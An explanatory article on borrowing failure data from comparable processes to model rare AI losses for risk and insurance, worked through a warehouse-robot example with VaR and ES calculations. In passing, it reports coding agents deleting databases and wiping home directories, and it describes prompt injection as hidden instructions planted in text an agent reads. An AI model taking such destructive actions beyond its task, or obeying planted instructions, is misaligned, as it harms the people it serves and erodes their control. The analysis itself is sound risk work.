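# Lookalike distributions: borrowed data as stand-ins for rare AI events in risk models

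## What a lookalike distribution is and why AI risk models use one

A lookalike distribution is a probability distribution that a risk modeller takes from a well-documented process and uses for an AI system that has little or no failure record of its own. For example, a warehouse firm might replace the workers who fetch ordered goods from the shelves with an AI-driven robot. The firm has years of records on how long each order took the workers, how often they fetched the wrong item, and what the mistakes cost. It has no data on the robot's rare failures, but its managers and its insurer want an estimate of the worst losses before the robot has run long enough to produce such data. The firm therefore finds a process that resembles the robot's work, fits a distribution to the records of that process, and uses the result until the robot has a record of its own.

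Perrier (2025) named the practice and supplied the warehouse example in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*. He describes a workflow as a chain of events (a demand forecast, then picking, then delivery), each with a random outcome, such as a cost or a delay, that follows a distribution F. When AI takes over a step, the modeller replaces that step's F with a new distribution, F(AI), and compares the total losses before and after. Usually nobody knows F(AI), so Perrier proposes approximating it from "comparable processes or partial automation scenarios". For the robot, he starts from older mechanical automation, whose failure times and defects engineers have long recorded. The modeller can then give the borrowed distribution a heavier tail, or start with the old process's distribution and refit it as the robot's data come in. Either way, the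 stand-in is by definition temporary, for use only until there are enough data on the AI itself.

The name "lookalike distribution" doesn't seem to have caught on, but the practice is much older and has other names. Reliability engineers use generic or surrogate data when a component has no failure history, and banks supplement their own loss records with external loss data from other banks. Recent work on AI uses other terms too. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which treats subscription software with a usage cap as a kind of insurance contract, calls borrowing from cloud outages and software supply-chain incidents "analogue calibration". Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, first estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how much AI raises it. Their baseline roughly corresponds to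 Perrier's borrowed distribution, and the experts' "uplift" to his adjustments.

### The vocabulary, in one small example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a run is one batch of orders. Under the old process, nothing goes wrong in 90 runs out of 100. In the other 10, a picker fetches the wrong item and the firm loses $500. These possible losses and their probabilities form the distribution of loss per run. Frequency is how often a loss event happens per unit of use, here 0.1 per run. Severity is how large the loss is when it happens, here $500. Exposure is the amount of use, here the number of runs. The expected loss is the product of the three, so over 1,000 runs it is 1,000 × 0.1 × $500 = $50,000.

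People often forget exposure, and leaving it out can reverse a conclusion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is a report on insuring AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight. It describes an index of publicly known AI incidents that roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Its index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the whole period. The lead author's company built both indices, and the report warns that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions. It also finds that the worst single incidents appear to be getting worse, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. A count of incidents alone would not show that frequency per use may be falling while severity rises.

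Now bring in the robot. Suppose it makes the ordinary mistakes exactly as often as people did, but on 2% of runs something goes badly wrong, a whole aisle of stock is ruined, say, and the firm loses $10,000. (Perrier also uses 2% for his picking robot, as a hypothesis.) The result is a mixture distribution: with probability 1 − ε the loss comes from an ordinary component and with probability ε from an extreme one, where ε, the failure weight, is 0.02. As a formula,

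F(AI)(x) = (1 − ε) · F(ordinary)(x) + ε · F(extreme)(x),

where each F gives the probability of a loss no larger than x. In 1,000 runs the firm should expect about 882 with no loss, 98 that cost $500 and 20 that cost $10,000. The first two groups form the body of the distribution, and the 20 disasters form its tail.

Two measures summarise how bad the bad outcomes are. Both need a confidence level α, such as 0.95. Value at Risk (VaR) is the smallest loss that the firm stays at or below with probability α:

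VaR(α) = the smallest x for which Pr(L ≤ x) ≥ α,

where L is the loss. Expected Shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases:

ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) · ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1.

If the thousand runs are ranked from least to most expensive, the 95% VaR is the loss in the 950th run, which is $500. The 95% ES is the average loss in the 50 runs after that. Of those, 30 cost $500 and 20 cost $10,000, so the ES is $4,300. The table also includes a version of the robot whose disasters cost ten times as much.

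| Who picks | Average loss per run | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $50 | $500 | $500 |
| Robot, disasters at $10,000 | $249 | $500 | $4,300 |
| Robot, disasters at $100,000 | $2,049 | $500 | $40,300 |

VaR is the same in all three rows because it is the loss at a single place in the queue. The disasters come after that place, so VaR doesn't change however large they get. A stricter level would capture these disasters (the 99% VaR is the loss at place 990, which is a disaster), but it would miss anything rarer than one run in a hundred. ES averages the losses from α to the end of the queue, so it rises whenever the disaster losses do.

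That makes ES more informative for someone worried about catastrophe, but also harder to get right. It rises more than ninefold between the second and third rows because of one assumption, the cost of a disaster, and the firm has no record of that cost. The ES reported for a new AI system therefore mostly reflects assumptions about its tail.

### Why AI losses have left so few data

The best evidence on the severity of losses comes from closed claims, which an insurer has settled and whose final cost it knows. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that closed-claim histories do not yet exist for AI agents. To develop a way of pricing the losses that agents cause, they instead used 25,000 simulated episodes, 1,000 logs of real coding agents, 10,037 entries from a public database of security incidents to check which kinds of loss to cover, and 31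 public cases to set the scale in dollars. Expert reviewers checked 300 of the loss labels and accepted 295 unchanged. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement supports the labelling rules but does not confirm the size of the losses. They offer their results as a guide to how policies compare, not as final insurance rates.

AI does cause losses, but they are hard to find in insurers' books. Trout and colleagues report that US consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, 140% more than the year before. According to the same report, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agent risk as of March 2026 was in "silent coverage", meaning cyber, liability and other ordinary policies that nobody wrote or priced with AI in mind. A claim under such a policy will probably be recorded as a cyber or professional-liability claim, with no flag to show that an agent caused it. Many insurers now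 respond by excluding AI from these policies. This makes the wording clearer, but an excluded loss produces no paid claim, so the exclusions may make the data worse for a while.

Public incident databases fill part of the gap, but their data is skewed. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorted 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database, a public archive, had collected between May and November 2025. Misuse made up 61% of them and unreliable outputs 27%. Biased decisions and drift (the slow decay of a model's performance) hardly appeared, which the paper attributes to such failures often happening inside companies that don't publish them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar concerns from a workshop of 22 experts. Developers publicise successes more readily than failures, entries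 often omit which AI capability was involved, and it can be hard to tell how much of an incident to blame on the AI and how much on the people using it. Estimates of the damage also vary widely between sources, which makes it hard to fit a severity distribution to them.

*AIDA* (2026) is the newest and largest collection, a registry of service disruptions at 30 AI and infrastructure providers from January 2025 to October 2026. It contains 2,977 incidents confirmed against primary sources such as the providers' official status records, enough to estimate how often these services go down. But it counts incidents, not insured losses, and an outage is only one way for an AI system to fail. If the warehouse robot depends on a model in the cloud, the registry can help estimate how often the robot will stand idle, but not how often it will put bleach in a box of baby food, because the provider's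 status page would show a healthy service throughout. Data on causes is also limited. Upstream cloud failures account for 27% of the model developers' disruptions that have a stated cause, but 95% of vendors' status reports give no root cause.

Even the neighbouring fields an AI modeller would want to borrow from have less data than one might hope. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026), which builds outage scenarios for insurers, describes the public data on cloud failures as "limited, heterogeneous, and often incomplete". It adds that past outages may be a poor guide to future systemic ones because the technology changes so quickly.

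Speed of change is the worst of these problems for AI, because waiting for more data doesn't solve it. In older lines of business, an insurer could offer narrow cover, wait for claims, and widen the cover as its tables improved. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for agents. The length of task that an agent can finish without human help is doubling about every four months, which means an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. By the time a loss has occurred and the insurer has settled it, the customer may be running a different model on different work. Their report does see an upside in faster learning, estimating that the cycle of development, deployment and learning from use takes about eight months for agentic AI, against roughly ten years for cars. That should help engineers fix the system, but it helps much less with estimating a very rare failure, because the runs already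 counted may not represent each new version.

### Rare events and new ones

"No data" can mean that an event is rare, or only that the system is new. Suppose the robot really does fail badly on 2% of runs. After its first ten runs there is still an 82% chance that the firm has seen no such failure, and the robot looks spotless. But the ignorance is short-lived: after about 150 runs the chance of having seen at least one reaches 95%. A failure that strikes once in 100,000 runs is another matter. To have the same 95% chance of seeing one, the firm needs about 300,000 runs, all with a robot that stays the same throughout. (Both sums also assume that the runs are independent of each other.)

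Aircraft are an old technology with excellent records, but some of their failures are required to be so rare that nobody can confirm the rate by counting. Murray and colleagues recount that under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 aircraft-years. A fleet of a thousand planes that never landed would need 114 years to fly that many hours.

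An event can also be of a new kind. Suppose a supplier changes its packaging, and the robot's vision system mistakes one product for another, so the robot sends out the wrong goods at full speed all night. Human pickers make mistakes too, but their records contain nothing like this, and another twenty years of those records would not help. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify and specify in advance the ways a system fails. This approach works well for reactors and aircraft, but much less well for AI systems that operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

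Modellers want a single stand-in to cover all of this, but it works much better for some parts than others. Borrowing works best when the system is merely new. Records of mechanical picking should give a tolerable idea of the robot's ordinary delays for the few months until it has its own records, and a poor choice will soon show. For rare events, the source needs to have run long enough to have had some large losses, and nobody at the warehouse will be able to check the estimate for years. The source has no data on events that are new in kind, so the modeller has to add them by hand through the extreme component of the mixture. In Perrier's example, both the 2% weight of that component and its heavy-tailed shape are assumptions. ES therefore depends most on the part of the distribution with the least borrowed data.

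Not everyone would fill that part by analogy. Murray and colleagues get their numbers from structured expert judgment. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which deals with AI events that analysts only partly understand, proposes that standing teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios and insurers estimate the probabilities and losses, with each group revising its work in response to the other's. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* therefore seems to go too far in calling analogue calibration "the only path" to estimating how AI catastrophes cluster, on the grounds that there are too few on record to fit anything directly. The lack of data also limits expert judgment and scenario writing, since experts struggle when they have nothing to calibrate on, but both methods can at least describe a failure that no older process has ever had.

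## Choosing the record to borrow from

A firm that uses a stand-in must choose whose records to fit it to. Perrier's two starting points for the warehouse, older robotic picking and the process that the AI replaced, are two different records. The choice matters a great deal for rare disasters, but it may not matter much for ordinary delays, because the robot's own data will soon correct a bad choice.

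Suppose the firm looks for data on disasters like the ruined aisle of stock and finds three sets of records (the figures are invented). Automated warehouse equipment of all kinds has a disaster on 0.1% of runs, robotic pickers on 0.5%, and machines that steer by AI vision, such as driverless forklifts, on 2%. Depending on which record it borrows, the firm should expect 1, 5 or 20 disasters over 1,000 runs. At $10,000 each, the expected loss ranges from $10,000 to $200,000.

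### The reference class problem

All three rates are correct, and the new robot belongs to all three groups. A single event belongs to many classes with different rates, and the data don't determine which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Insurers have long had to choose anyway. Markus Gesmann, an insurance researcher, said at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) that Lloyd's of London treated the first car it insured as a ship that navigated on land.

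Hans Reichenbach, who discussed the problem in 1949, advised taking the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This rules out warehouse equipment in general, since robotic pickers are a narrower class within it. It doesn't help the firm choose between robotic pickers and AI-vision machines, because neither group contains the other. Reichenbach saw no formal solution to this and thought the only course was to gather data on the overlap. Here the overlap is robotic pickers that steer by AI, the group with no data. Its rate may not fall between 0.5% and 2%. Good vision might prevent most of the collisions that ruin stock, or a strong arm combined with unreliable vision might be worse than anything in either record.

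Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what the robot's probability of failure really is. He thinks this problem disappears once people treat every probability as the probability of one thing given another. The chance of a disaster is 0.5% given that the machine is a robotic picker and 2% given that it steers by AI vision, and the two statements don't conflict. The epistemological problem is which of these probabilities should guide a decision, such as whether the firm should buy insurance, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

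*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that someone who makes a great many predictions at once can use statistical tools to keep the reference class problem small overall, though not to solve it for any individual case. That might eventually help an insurer that covers thousands of robots and sees how each one turns out, but it won't help with the first robot.

The firm has to act on some rate, even if it refuses to borrow one because the choice of record seems arbitrary. If an insurer offers to cover the disasters in 1,000 runs for $20,000, the premium equals the expected loss at a rate of 0.2%. A manager who accepts or declines on instinct is acting as if the true rate were above or below that (leaving aside the extra that people reasonably pay to avoid a ruinous loss). If the manager names a class instead, colleagues can challenge it in ways they can't challenge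 a hunch. For example, an engineer can point out that driverless forklifts carry much heavier loads, and the firm can drop or adjust that record. Hunches also tend to be too optimistic. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people underestimate the costs and risks of their own plans, partly because they neglect how similar plans turned out.

I think this reply succeeds, but it only supports using several classes and arguing for them openly. Their rates are still not measurements of the robot, and a manager who wants a low number can keep trying classes until one gives it. Writing down the candidate classes before calculating anything makes that harder.

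### What any borrowing assumes

Anyone arguing for a class has to explain why losses in the source should resemble losses in the target. Five assumptions matter most. Few sources meet all five, but a source that fails one can still be useful for part of the estimate, so it's worth checking each assumption separately.

1. The same mechanism causes the failures. Older robotic pickers drop boxes because a gripper has worn out or a belt has jammed. To check whether the new robot is similar, the firm can sort its failures in trials by cause and count how many have a counterpart in the older record. AI agents break the assumption when they are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. As Trout and colleagues point out, phishing does something similar to employees, but conventional security software has no such weakness. A record of ordinary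 software breaches would therefore miss it.

2. Both records use the same unit of exposure. If people and robots each make one mistake per 1,000 items, but a person picks 100 items an hour and a robot 300, the robot makes three times as many mistakes per hour. The check is to convert both records to several units and see whether the comparison changes. Insurers usually measure exposure by a customer's size or revenue, which breaks down for AI. Trout and colleagues contrast a firm that occasionally uses an internal tool to summarise documents with one that runs fleets of customer-service agents. The two could have the same revenue.

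3. Both records start at the same size of loss. The modeller can find the smallest loss in each record, discard everything below the higher of the two minimums, and compare what is left. Public AI cases often fail this check. Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed a refund policy and cost the airline $812, and the case became famous. A clerk who made the same mistake would probably have left no public trace, so a simple count of public cases makes the chatbot look worse than the clerk.

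4. The process is stable over time. The check is to split the source record by date, fit each half, and compare the results. Anaesthesia would fail it: Trout and colleagues report that about one patient in 10,000 died in the 1970s but only one in 100,000 by the 1990s, so a pooled rate would describe neither decade. Gesmann raises the same worry about weather records as the climate changes, and about motor records as cars begin to drive themselves. The target has to be stable too, and a provider that replaces the model inside a running agent can break the assumption overnight.

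5. The same causes produce the largest losses. Ordinary and extreme losses often have different causes, so a good match in the body of the distribution says little about the tail. The modeller should take the ten largest losses in the source, write down what caused each, and ask whether the AI system could cause the same thing. The reverse question matters as well: could the AI cause a loss that big in a way the source never has? Employees don't all change their habits on the same morning, but a provider can update every copy of an agent at once. A record of individual human errors contains no loss of that kind.

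### The usual sources compared

| Source | What plausibly transfers | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical automation | Wear, jams, repair times, the cost of a stopped line | Errors of perception or judgment, especially when the machine seems to be working normally |
| Human workers | The cost of an ordinary mistake, the harm it does to customers | Error rates, the independence of one worker's mistakes from another's, the limits that human speed puts on damage |
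| Cyber losses | The cost of breaches, outages and recovery; the way one supplier's fault reaches many customers | The frequency of attacks, the mix of incidents, losses that involve no attacker |
| Professional liability | The legal cost of bad advice, the delay between a mistake and a claim | Error rates per professional, the usual range of tasks |
| Terrorism insurance | Ways to limit the damage when one event hits many policies, the idea of an adversary who adapts | The frequency of attacks, losses tied to particular buildings |
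| Pandemic insurance | Scenarios in which losses arrive everywhere at once | Claims frequencies, the way a disease spreads |

Mechanical automation is the natural source of borrowed data for the warehouse. Perrier suggests Gamma and Weibull distributions, which are commonly used to model waiting and failure times, but his illustrations don't include actual failure records. A firm that follows his suggestion still has to find that data, preferably from machines that handle similar goods.

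Human workers and professionals look closer to an AI agent, since the agent often takes over their tasks, but their failures resemble an agent's more in consequences than in causes. Trout and colleagues observe that human professionals don't typically break down and adopt a new persona after a catastrophic mistake, as some agents have. Liability cover for technology firms is an awkward match because most of the software behind those claims is deterministic and has a limited purpose, whereas customers give agents open-ended instructions.

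Cyber insurance has more relevant data than most of these fields, but modellers still have to choose a reference class within it. Trout and colleagues compare loss ratios (claims and defence costs as a share of premiums) among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups. In 2019, the worst quarter of insurers had a ratio 53 percentage points above the best quarter. In 2020, as ransomware attacks surged, the gap was 74 points. Two modellers who both borrowed "cyber losses" that year could have ended up with very different records. Jackson and colleagues add that the standard methods for quantifying cyber risk assume human attackers whose characteristics are fairly stable. Those methods can't represent an AI system as the attacker, or a capability that improves quickly enough to change which weaknesses an attacker can exploit.

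Terrorism and pandemics are attractive analogies for an AI catastrophe because each can cause losses far beyond one insurer's means, but they offer little help in estimating frequency. Gesmann explains that after a major attack customers often perceive a higher risk than insurers do, which lets insurers charge more, so premiums are a poor guide to how often attacks happen. Pandemic cover has an even thinner record. At the same workshop, the moderator Michele Wucker recounted that reinsurers had once studied it exhaustively and that none chose to sell it. Comparing an AI catastrophe to "terrorism or a pandemic" also leaves its severity uncertain by a factor of more than 130. Trout and colleagues put US losses at roughly $150 billion for the September 11 attacks and $20 trillion for COVID-19, both in 2026 dollars.

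### Borrowing costs without borrowing rates

In most rows of the table, the severity of a loss transfers better than its frequency, because severity depends largely on what the failure damages, whom it hurts and what a court awards. Frequency depends much more on how the system works, which AI changes. A modeller can therefore take severity from one record and frequency from another.

Trout and colleagues recommend a similar approach, estimating severity, probability and usage separately. For severity, they propose extrapolating from non-AI incidents in the same category. They argue that the legal exposure when a chatbot reproduces copyrighted text is not fundamentally different from when an employee does, and that the same holds for data breaches, bad financial advice and defamation. They consider probability harder to estimate. Until claims data mature, they would use performance evaluations,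 which count the particular system's failures in simulated ordinary use.

The history of anaesthesia supports tracking how often failures happen separately from how much each one costs. Deaths fell tenfold while the average payment per paid claim rose. Anyone who tracked only total losses could not have separated the large improvement in safety from the rise in payments.

Xu and colleagues are stricter about external records, using them to check their assumptions but never to estimate how often agents cause claims. Their 10,037 incidents come from the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of mostly data breaches. A program sorted each incident into one or more categories of loss, such as exposure of private data or disruption of operations, to see whether the categories in their model also occur in real incidents. All but one incident fitted at least one category. This is a fairly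 easy test to pass, because the categories are broad and include one for physical and environmental events that the model doesn't cover. The test also shows only that the categories can hold known cyber losses, and agents might still cause losses that fit none of them.

Xu and colleagues were right not to borrow the same database's frequencies. About 93% of its incidents involve exposed private data or secrets, while the coding-agent incidents they describe are mostly deleted databases and wiped home directories. A modeller who copied the database's proportions would expect agents to leak data far more often than they delete it. Xu and colleagues' simulation instead bases frequency on published benchmark results, with average failure rates from 7% of episodes for document work to 15% for financial work. They acknowledge that failing a task is only a proxy for causing a claimable loss.

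The scale of losses in dollars is checked against 31 public events, which range from Air Canada's $812 loss to the projected $2.3 billion cost of a cyberattack on the payments firm Change Healthcare. The amounts differ in kind. The Change Healthcare figure is the company's own projection, while the $500 million figure for Delta's losses from a faulty software update is the airline's claim and is disputed. Coverage is also uneven, with ten events for coding, two for finance and one for document work.

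The warehouse example suggests that part of the severity transfers from humans to robots. Sending a customer the wrong item costs $500 whether a hand or a gripper picked it. But a person who confuses two products will probably find out after a few boxes, while the robot might ship 400 of them overnight, at a cost of $200,000. The severity of an incident is the cost per item multiplied by the number of items affected before someone intervenes. A risk model can take the cost per item from the human record, but that record is little help in estimating how many items a robot will get wrong in one go.

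The copyright example has the same weakness, since a chatbot can repeat a passage to thousands of users before anyone objects. The cost per victim may also depend on who pays. Trout and colleagues expect that some wrongful-death suits over AI could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, partly because the defendants are wealthy. A figure borrowed from cases against small firms would be too low.

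The tail is where severity transfers worst, and the anchor for financial losses shows how little a single large event can check. Xu and colleagues use Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $460 million in 2012 when a software deployment went wrong (elsewhere in the same paper the figure is $440 million). They model the cost of financial claims with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, here with mean 12 and standard deviation 1.5. The average claim is then about $501,000. Knight's loss lies

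(ln 460,000,000 − 12) / 1.5 ≈ 5.3

standard deviations above the centre of the curve, so the model would produce a loss that large about once in 17 million claims. That may be reasonable for the customers in the simulation, whose financial operations expose $250,000 of assets on average. But if Knight is too large to be one of those customers, its loss can't tell anyone whether their tail has the right shape.

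So the firm can reasonably borrow the cost per item or per victim when the harm is of the same physical or legal kind. To estimate the number of items per incident, it needs evidence about the AI system itself. Trout and colleagues suggest using red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, to estimate the upper end of severity. In the warehouse, this would mean swapping two labels on purpose and timing how long the staff take to notice.

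### How source records distort losses

Even a suitable record gives an imperfect picture of the process behind it. Suppose pickers at another company make 100 mistakes, of which 80 cost $100 and 20 cost $2,100, so the true average is $500. If supervisors report every expensive mistake but only a quarter of the cheap ones, the log contains 40 mistakes with an average cost of $1,100. If the firm instead gets its data from an insurer that ignores losses below $1,000, it sees only the 20 expensive mistakes, with an average cost of $2,100.

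These errors partly cancel if the firm takes frequency and severity from the same record. Suppose the true frequency is 0.1 mistakes per run, so the true expected loss is $50 per run. The insurer's file gives 0.02 × $2,100 = $42, which is slightly low because the small losses are missing. But if the firm counts every mistake in its own log and takes the average cost from the insurer, it gets 0.1 × $2,100 = $210. A modeller who borrows severity separately must therefore first bring both records to the same threshold, or the combined estimate can be worse than one from either record alone.

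Insurance payment files can also understate the largest losses. Under the default contract in Xu and colleagues' simulation, the customer bears a deductible of $2,000 or 5% of the exposed assets, whichever is smaller. The insurer pays at most $5,000 or 80% of the assets, whichever is larger. A customer with $35,000 at risk would therefore have a deductible of $1,750 and a limit of $28,000. A $200,000 loss would enter the payment file as $28,000, and a $1,500 loss would not enter it at all. A modeller who wants the tail needs the full loss before the deductible and limit are applied.

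Selection is harder to correct, because it depends on who is in the record. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms and by 250% across the economy. They attribute results like this to insurers' choice of customers, required security controls and advice on preventing losses. Whatever the cause, an uninsured firm that borrowed the insurers' trend would underestimate the growth in its own losses. Insurers' records also leave out most near misses, although Gesmann notes that devices that track driving behaviour have begun to change this for cars.

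Clean records of activity without AI are becoming scarce. Jackson and colleagues warn that data on cyberattacks carried out without advanced language models will be increasingly hard to find, because people are building AI into their operations in ways that outsiders can't easily see. Public portals that track software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. This is a serious problem for Murray and colleagues' method, which adds AI's effect to a baseline with little or no AI.

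Suppose there would be 100 attacks a year without AI, and AI raises that to 150. A modeller who mistakes the 150 for a no-AI baseline and multiplies it by 1.5 gets 225, which counts AI's contribution twice. Older records avoid this but may not meet the stability assumption, since defences and attackers have both changed. Jackson and colleagues think the only way to estimate AI's effect may be to recruit participants and study how much AI helps them. This is easier for a warehouse, which can save a detailed log of its human pickers before any AI starts to plan their routes.

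### A procedure for choosing

The firm should first list its candidate records and note which part of the estimate each might supply. It can then score each record against the five assumptions, giving 2 if the assumption holds, 1 if it partly holds and 0 if it fails. The scores below are illustrative judgments for the warehouse.

| Candidate record | Mechanism | Exposure | Threshold | Stability | Tail causes |
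|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic pickers without AI | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The firm's human pickers | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-vision machines | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An insurer's stock-loss claims | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A record should be judged on the checks relevant to its intended use rather than by adding up its row, because a good match on exposure can't compensate for a tail with the wrong causes. The human pickers' record can supply the rate and cost of ordinary mistakes. The insurer's claims are useless for estimating frequency, but they can help with severity, because a ruined aisle costs much the same whatever ruined it.

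The firm should keep at least two sources for the frequency of disasters, preferably with different weaknesses, because two records with the same flaw could give similar rates that are both wrong. Robotic pickers have a long and stable record, but it includes none of the new robot's vision failures. AI-vision machines do have those failures, but their technology changes quickly and they do other work. The firm keeps both rates, 0.5% from the pickers and 2% from the AI-vision machines. It also keeps two estimates of the cost of a disaster, $10,000 from its own accounts and $30,000 from the insurer's claims.

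Carrying the sources through the model means running every combination. With ordinary mistakes unchanged at $500 each on 10% of the other runs, the 95% ES per run is:

| Disaster rate | Disaster costs $10,000 | Disaster costs $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, from robotic pickers | $1,450 | $3,450 |
| 2%, from AI-vision machines | $4,300 | $12,300 |

Averaging the four results would give about $5,400, but none of the records produces that figure, and it hides the disagreement between them. The firm should report the range with the sources behind each end, and add that the truth may lie outside it, for the reason that troubled Reichenbach. If the firm would buy the same insurance whether the ES was $1,450 or $12,300, it doesn't need to choose between the records yet. Otherwise, another week spent on failure rates will probably be worth more than another week spent on prices, because the table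 shows that switching the source of the disaster rate multiplies the ES by 3.0 to 3.6, while switching the source of the cost multiplies it by 2.4 to 2.9.

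## Building the stand-in from borrowed data

Once the firm has chosen its records, it has to turn them into a distribution for an AI system that appears in none of them. Perrier keeps the borrowed distribution and mixes in a second one for extreme failures. Murray and colleagues instead scale each borrowed rate and cost by the difference they expect AI to make. Both methods rely on experts for the most important numbers, but the experts answer different questions.

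### Adding a tail

Perrier's tail adjustment has four steps.

1. Fit a distribution to records of automation without AI. For picking times he suggests a Gamma distribution, which has a shape k and a scale θ. Its mean is k × θ.
2. Choose the failure weight ε, the probability that a run ends in an extreme failure.
3. Choose a heavy-tailed distribution for the extreme failures. His suggestion is the generalised Pareto, for which the probability that a failure Z exceeds a size z is Pr(Z > z) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ), with a scale σ and a shape ξ above zero.
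4. For each simulated run, draw from the fitted distribution with probability 1 − ε and from the heavy-tailed one with probability ε.

The result is the same kind of mixture as in the example with $10,000 disasters, with continuous distributions in place of the fixed sums.

"Heavy-tailed" describes how quickly large outcomes become rare. Far out in a Gamma distribution, each extra minute of delay cuts the remaining probability by a roughly constant factor, so very long delays almost never happen. In a Pareto tail, doubling the delay cuts that probability by a constant factor, so delays ten or a hundred times the usual length remain possible.

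The first step uses data, but for ε and ξ Perrier relies on experts' judgment of how prone the AI is to rare failures in unusual situations, and he expects to revise both once the AI has a record. A warehouse engineer may well have an opinion about ε, since "one run in fifty" is easy to picture, but hardly anyone has one about ξ. It helps to ask instead what share of the failures that last more than an hour last more than two. In a Pareto tail with index a (which equals 1/ξ), that share is 2^(−a). An engineer who answers "a quarter" has chosen a = 2, and one who answers "a third" has chosen a ≈ 1.6. "Half" means a = 1, which makes the average failure infinitely long. These answers sound similar, and few engineers could defend one against another, but the choice has a large effect on Expected Shortfall.

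The modeller also has to check what the borrowed record already contains. If the log of older robotic pickers includes two-hour belt jams, the fitted distribution already covers some long delays before anyone adds a tail, and ε should stand only for the failures that AI introduces. If the new robot has no belt, the modeller should remove the jams before fitting. The mixture keeps 1 − ε of everything in the old record, so with ε at 2% the model would otherwise give the new robot belt jams at 98% of the old rate.

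### The picking example

In Perrier's worked example, human picking times follow a Gamma distribution with shape 5 and scale 2, with a mean of 10 time units. The AI picker's ordinary times follow a Gamma distribution with shape 8 and scale 1, with a mean of 8. On 2% of runs the AI "fails drastically", and its time comes from a Pareto distribution instead.

The example departs from the recipe only in the AI's ordinary times, which should come from a record of older robots. Perrier instead offers a shape of 8 and a scale of 1 as a hypothesis. He borrows only the choice of a Gamma, which other researchers have used for picking times. His parameters make the AI faster than people and also more consistent, since its standard deviation is 35% of the mean and theirs is 45%. The greater consistency is another assumption, though it may be true of a real robot.

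Nobody can reproduce Perrier's tail from the paper alone, because the description of the extreme delays is incomplete. He gives neither the index of the Pareto distribution nor its scale, which sets the shortest possible delay, and the address of the code repository he cites is redacted. For AI delivery, he gives no value for the failure weight or for either parameter of the failure distribution.

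Judging by Perrier's results, the "extreme" picking delays he simulated were probably quite short. When AI takes over only the picking stage, the average total for the simulated workflow is 10.86. Ordinary picks should contribute 0.98 × 8 = 7.84 to that average and deliveries 3.08, while the forecast errors average zero. That already makes 10.92, which leaves nothing for the extreme delays. If they had averaged 100 minutes, they would have added another 2. Random noise could obscure a small contribution (the simulation without AI came out 0.11 below its exact average), but probably not one that large.

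This mistake is easy to make because some software sets the minimum of a Pareto distribution to 1 by default. With a minimum of 1 minute and an index of 2, 98% of the extreme delays would be shorter than the AI's average ordinary pick.

Suppose instead that an extreme delay lasts at least 30 minutes and that the index is 2 (both numbers are invented). A quarter of these delays then last more than an hour. The table gives the probability that a pick takes longer than a given time.

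| Longer than | Human picker | AI, ordinary times only | AI, with extreme delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| 20 minutes | 2.9% | 0.08% | 2.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.09% | under 0.0001% | 2.0% |
| 60 minutes | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | 0.5% |
| 300 minutes | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | 0.02% |

The AI is less likely than a person to take longer than 20 minutes, but more likely to exceed any threshold above about 21 minutes. Its extreme delays average 60 minutes, so its overall average is 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 60 = 9.04 minutes, which is still better than the 10 minutes for people. The AI would be slower on average only if its extreme delays averaged more than 108 minutes. A manager who looked only at average times would therefore see an improvement under a wide range of assumptions about the tail.

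### Checking that the tail is a tail

Perrier gives every parameter of his AI demand forecaster except the exact failure weight, so readers can check the constructed tail. He measures errors in percent. The old forecasting method's errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 15. The AI's ordinary errors are also normal, with a standard deviation of 10. In the remaining runs, about 2% of the total, the error comes from a lognormal distribution with parameters 1 and 0.8, meant to represent occasional extreme errors. Perrier calculates that these errors have a mean of about 3.74 and describes them as large compared with the ordinary ones.

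The "failures" are smaller than the ordinary errors, which average zero only because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Ignoring the sign, the average ordinary error is 10 × √(2/π), or about 8. A typical failure is less than half that size, and only about 5% of failures exceed 10. Adding the failures even reduces the forecaster's average absolute error slightly, from 7.98 to 7.89.

The lognormal has a heavier tail than the normal, so the failures must dominate above some error size. To find that size, the modeller multiplies each component's exceedance probability (the chance that it produces an error above a given size) by its weight in the mixture and compares the results. The next table shows how many errors each component would produce in a million runs.

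| Error above | From ordinary errors | From failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 155,000 | 1,035 |
| 20 | 22,300 | 126 |
| 30 | 1,320 | 27 |
| 40 | 31 | 8 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

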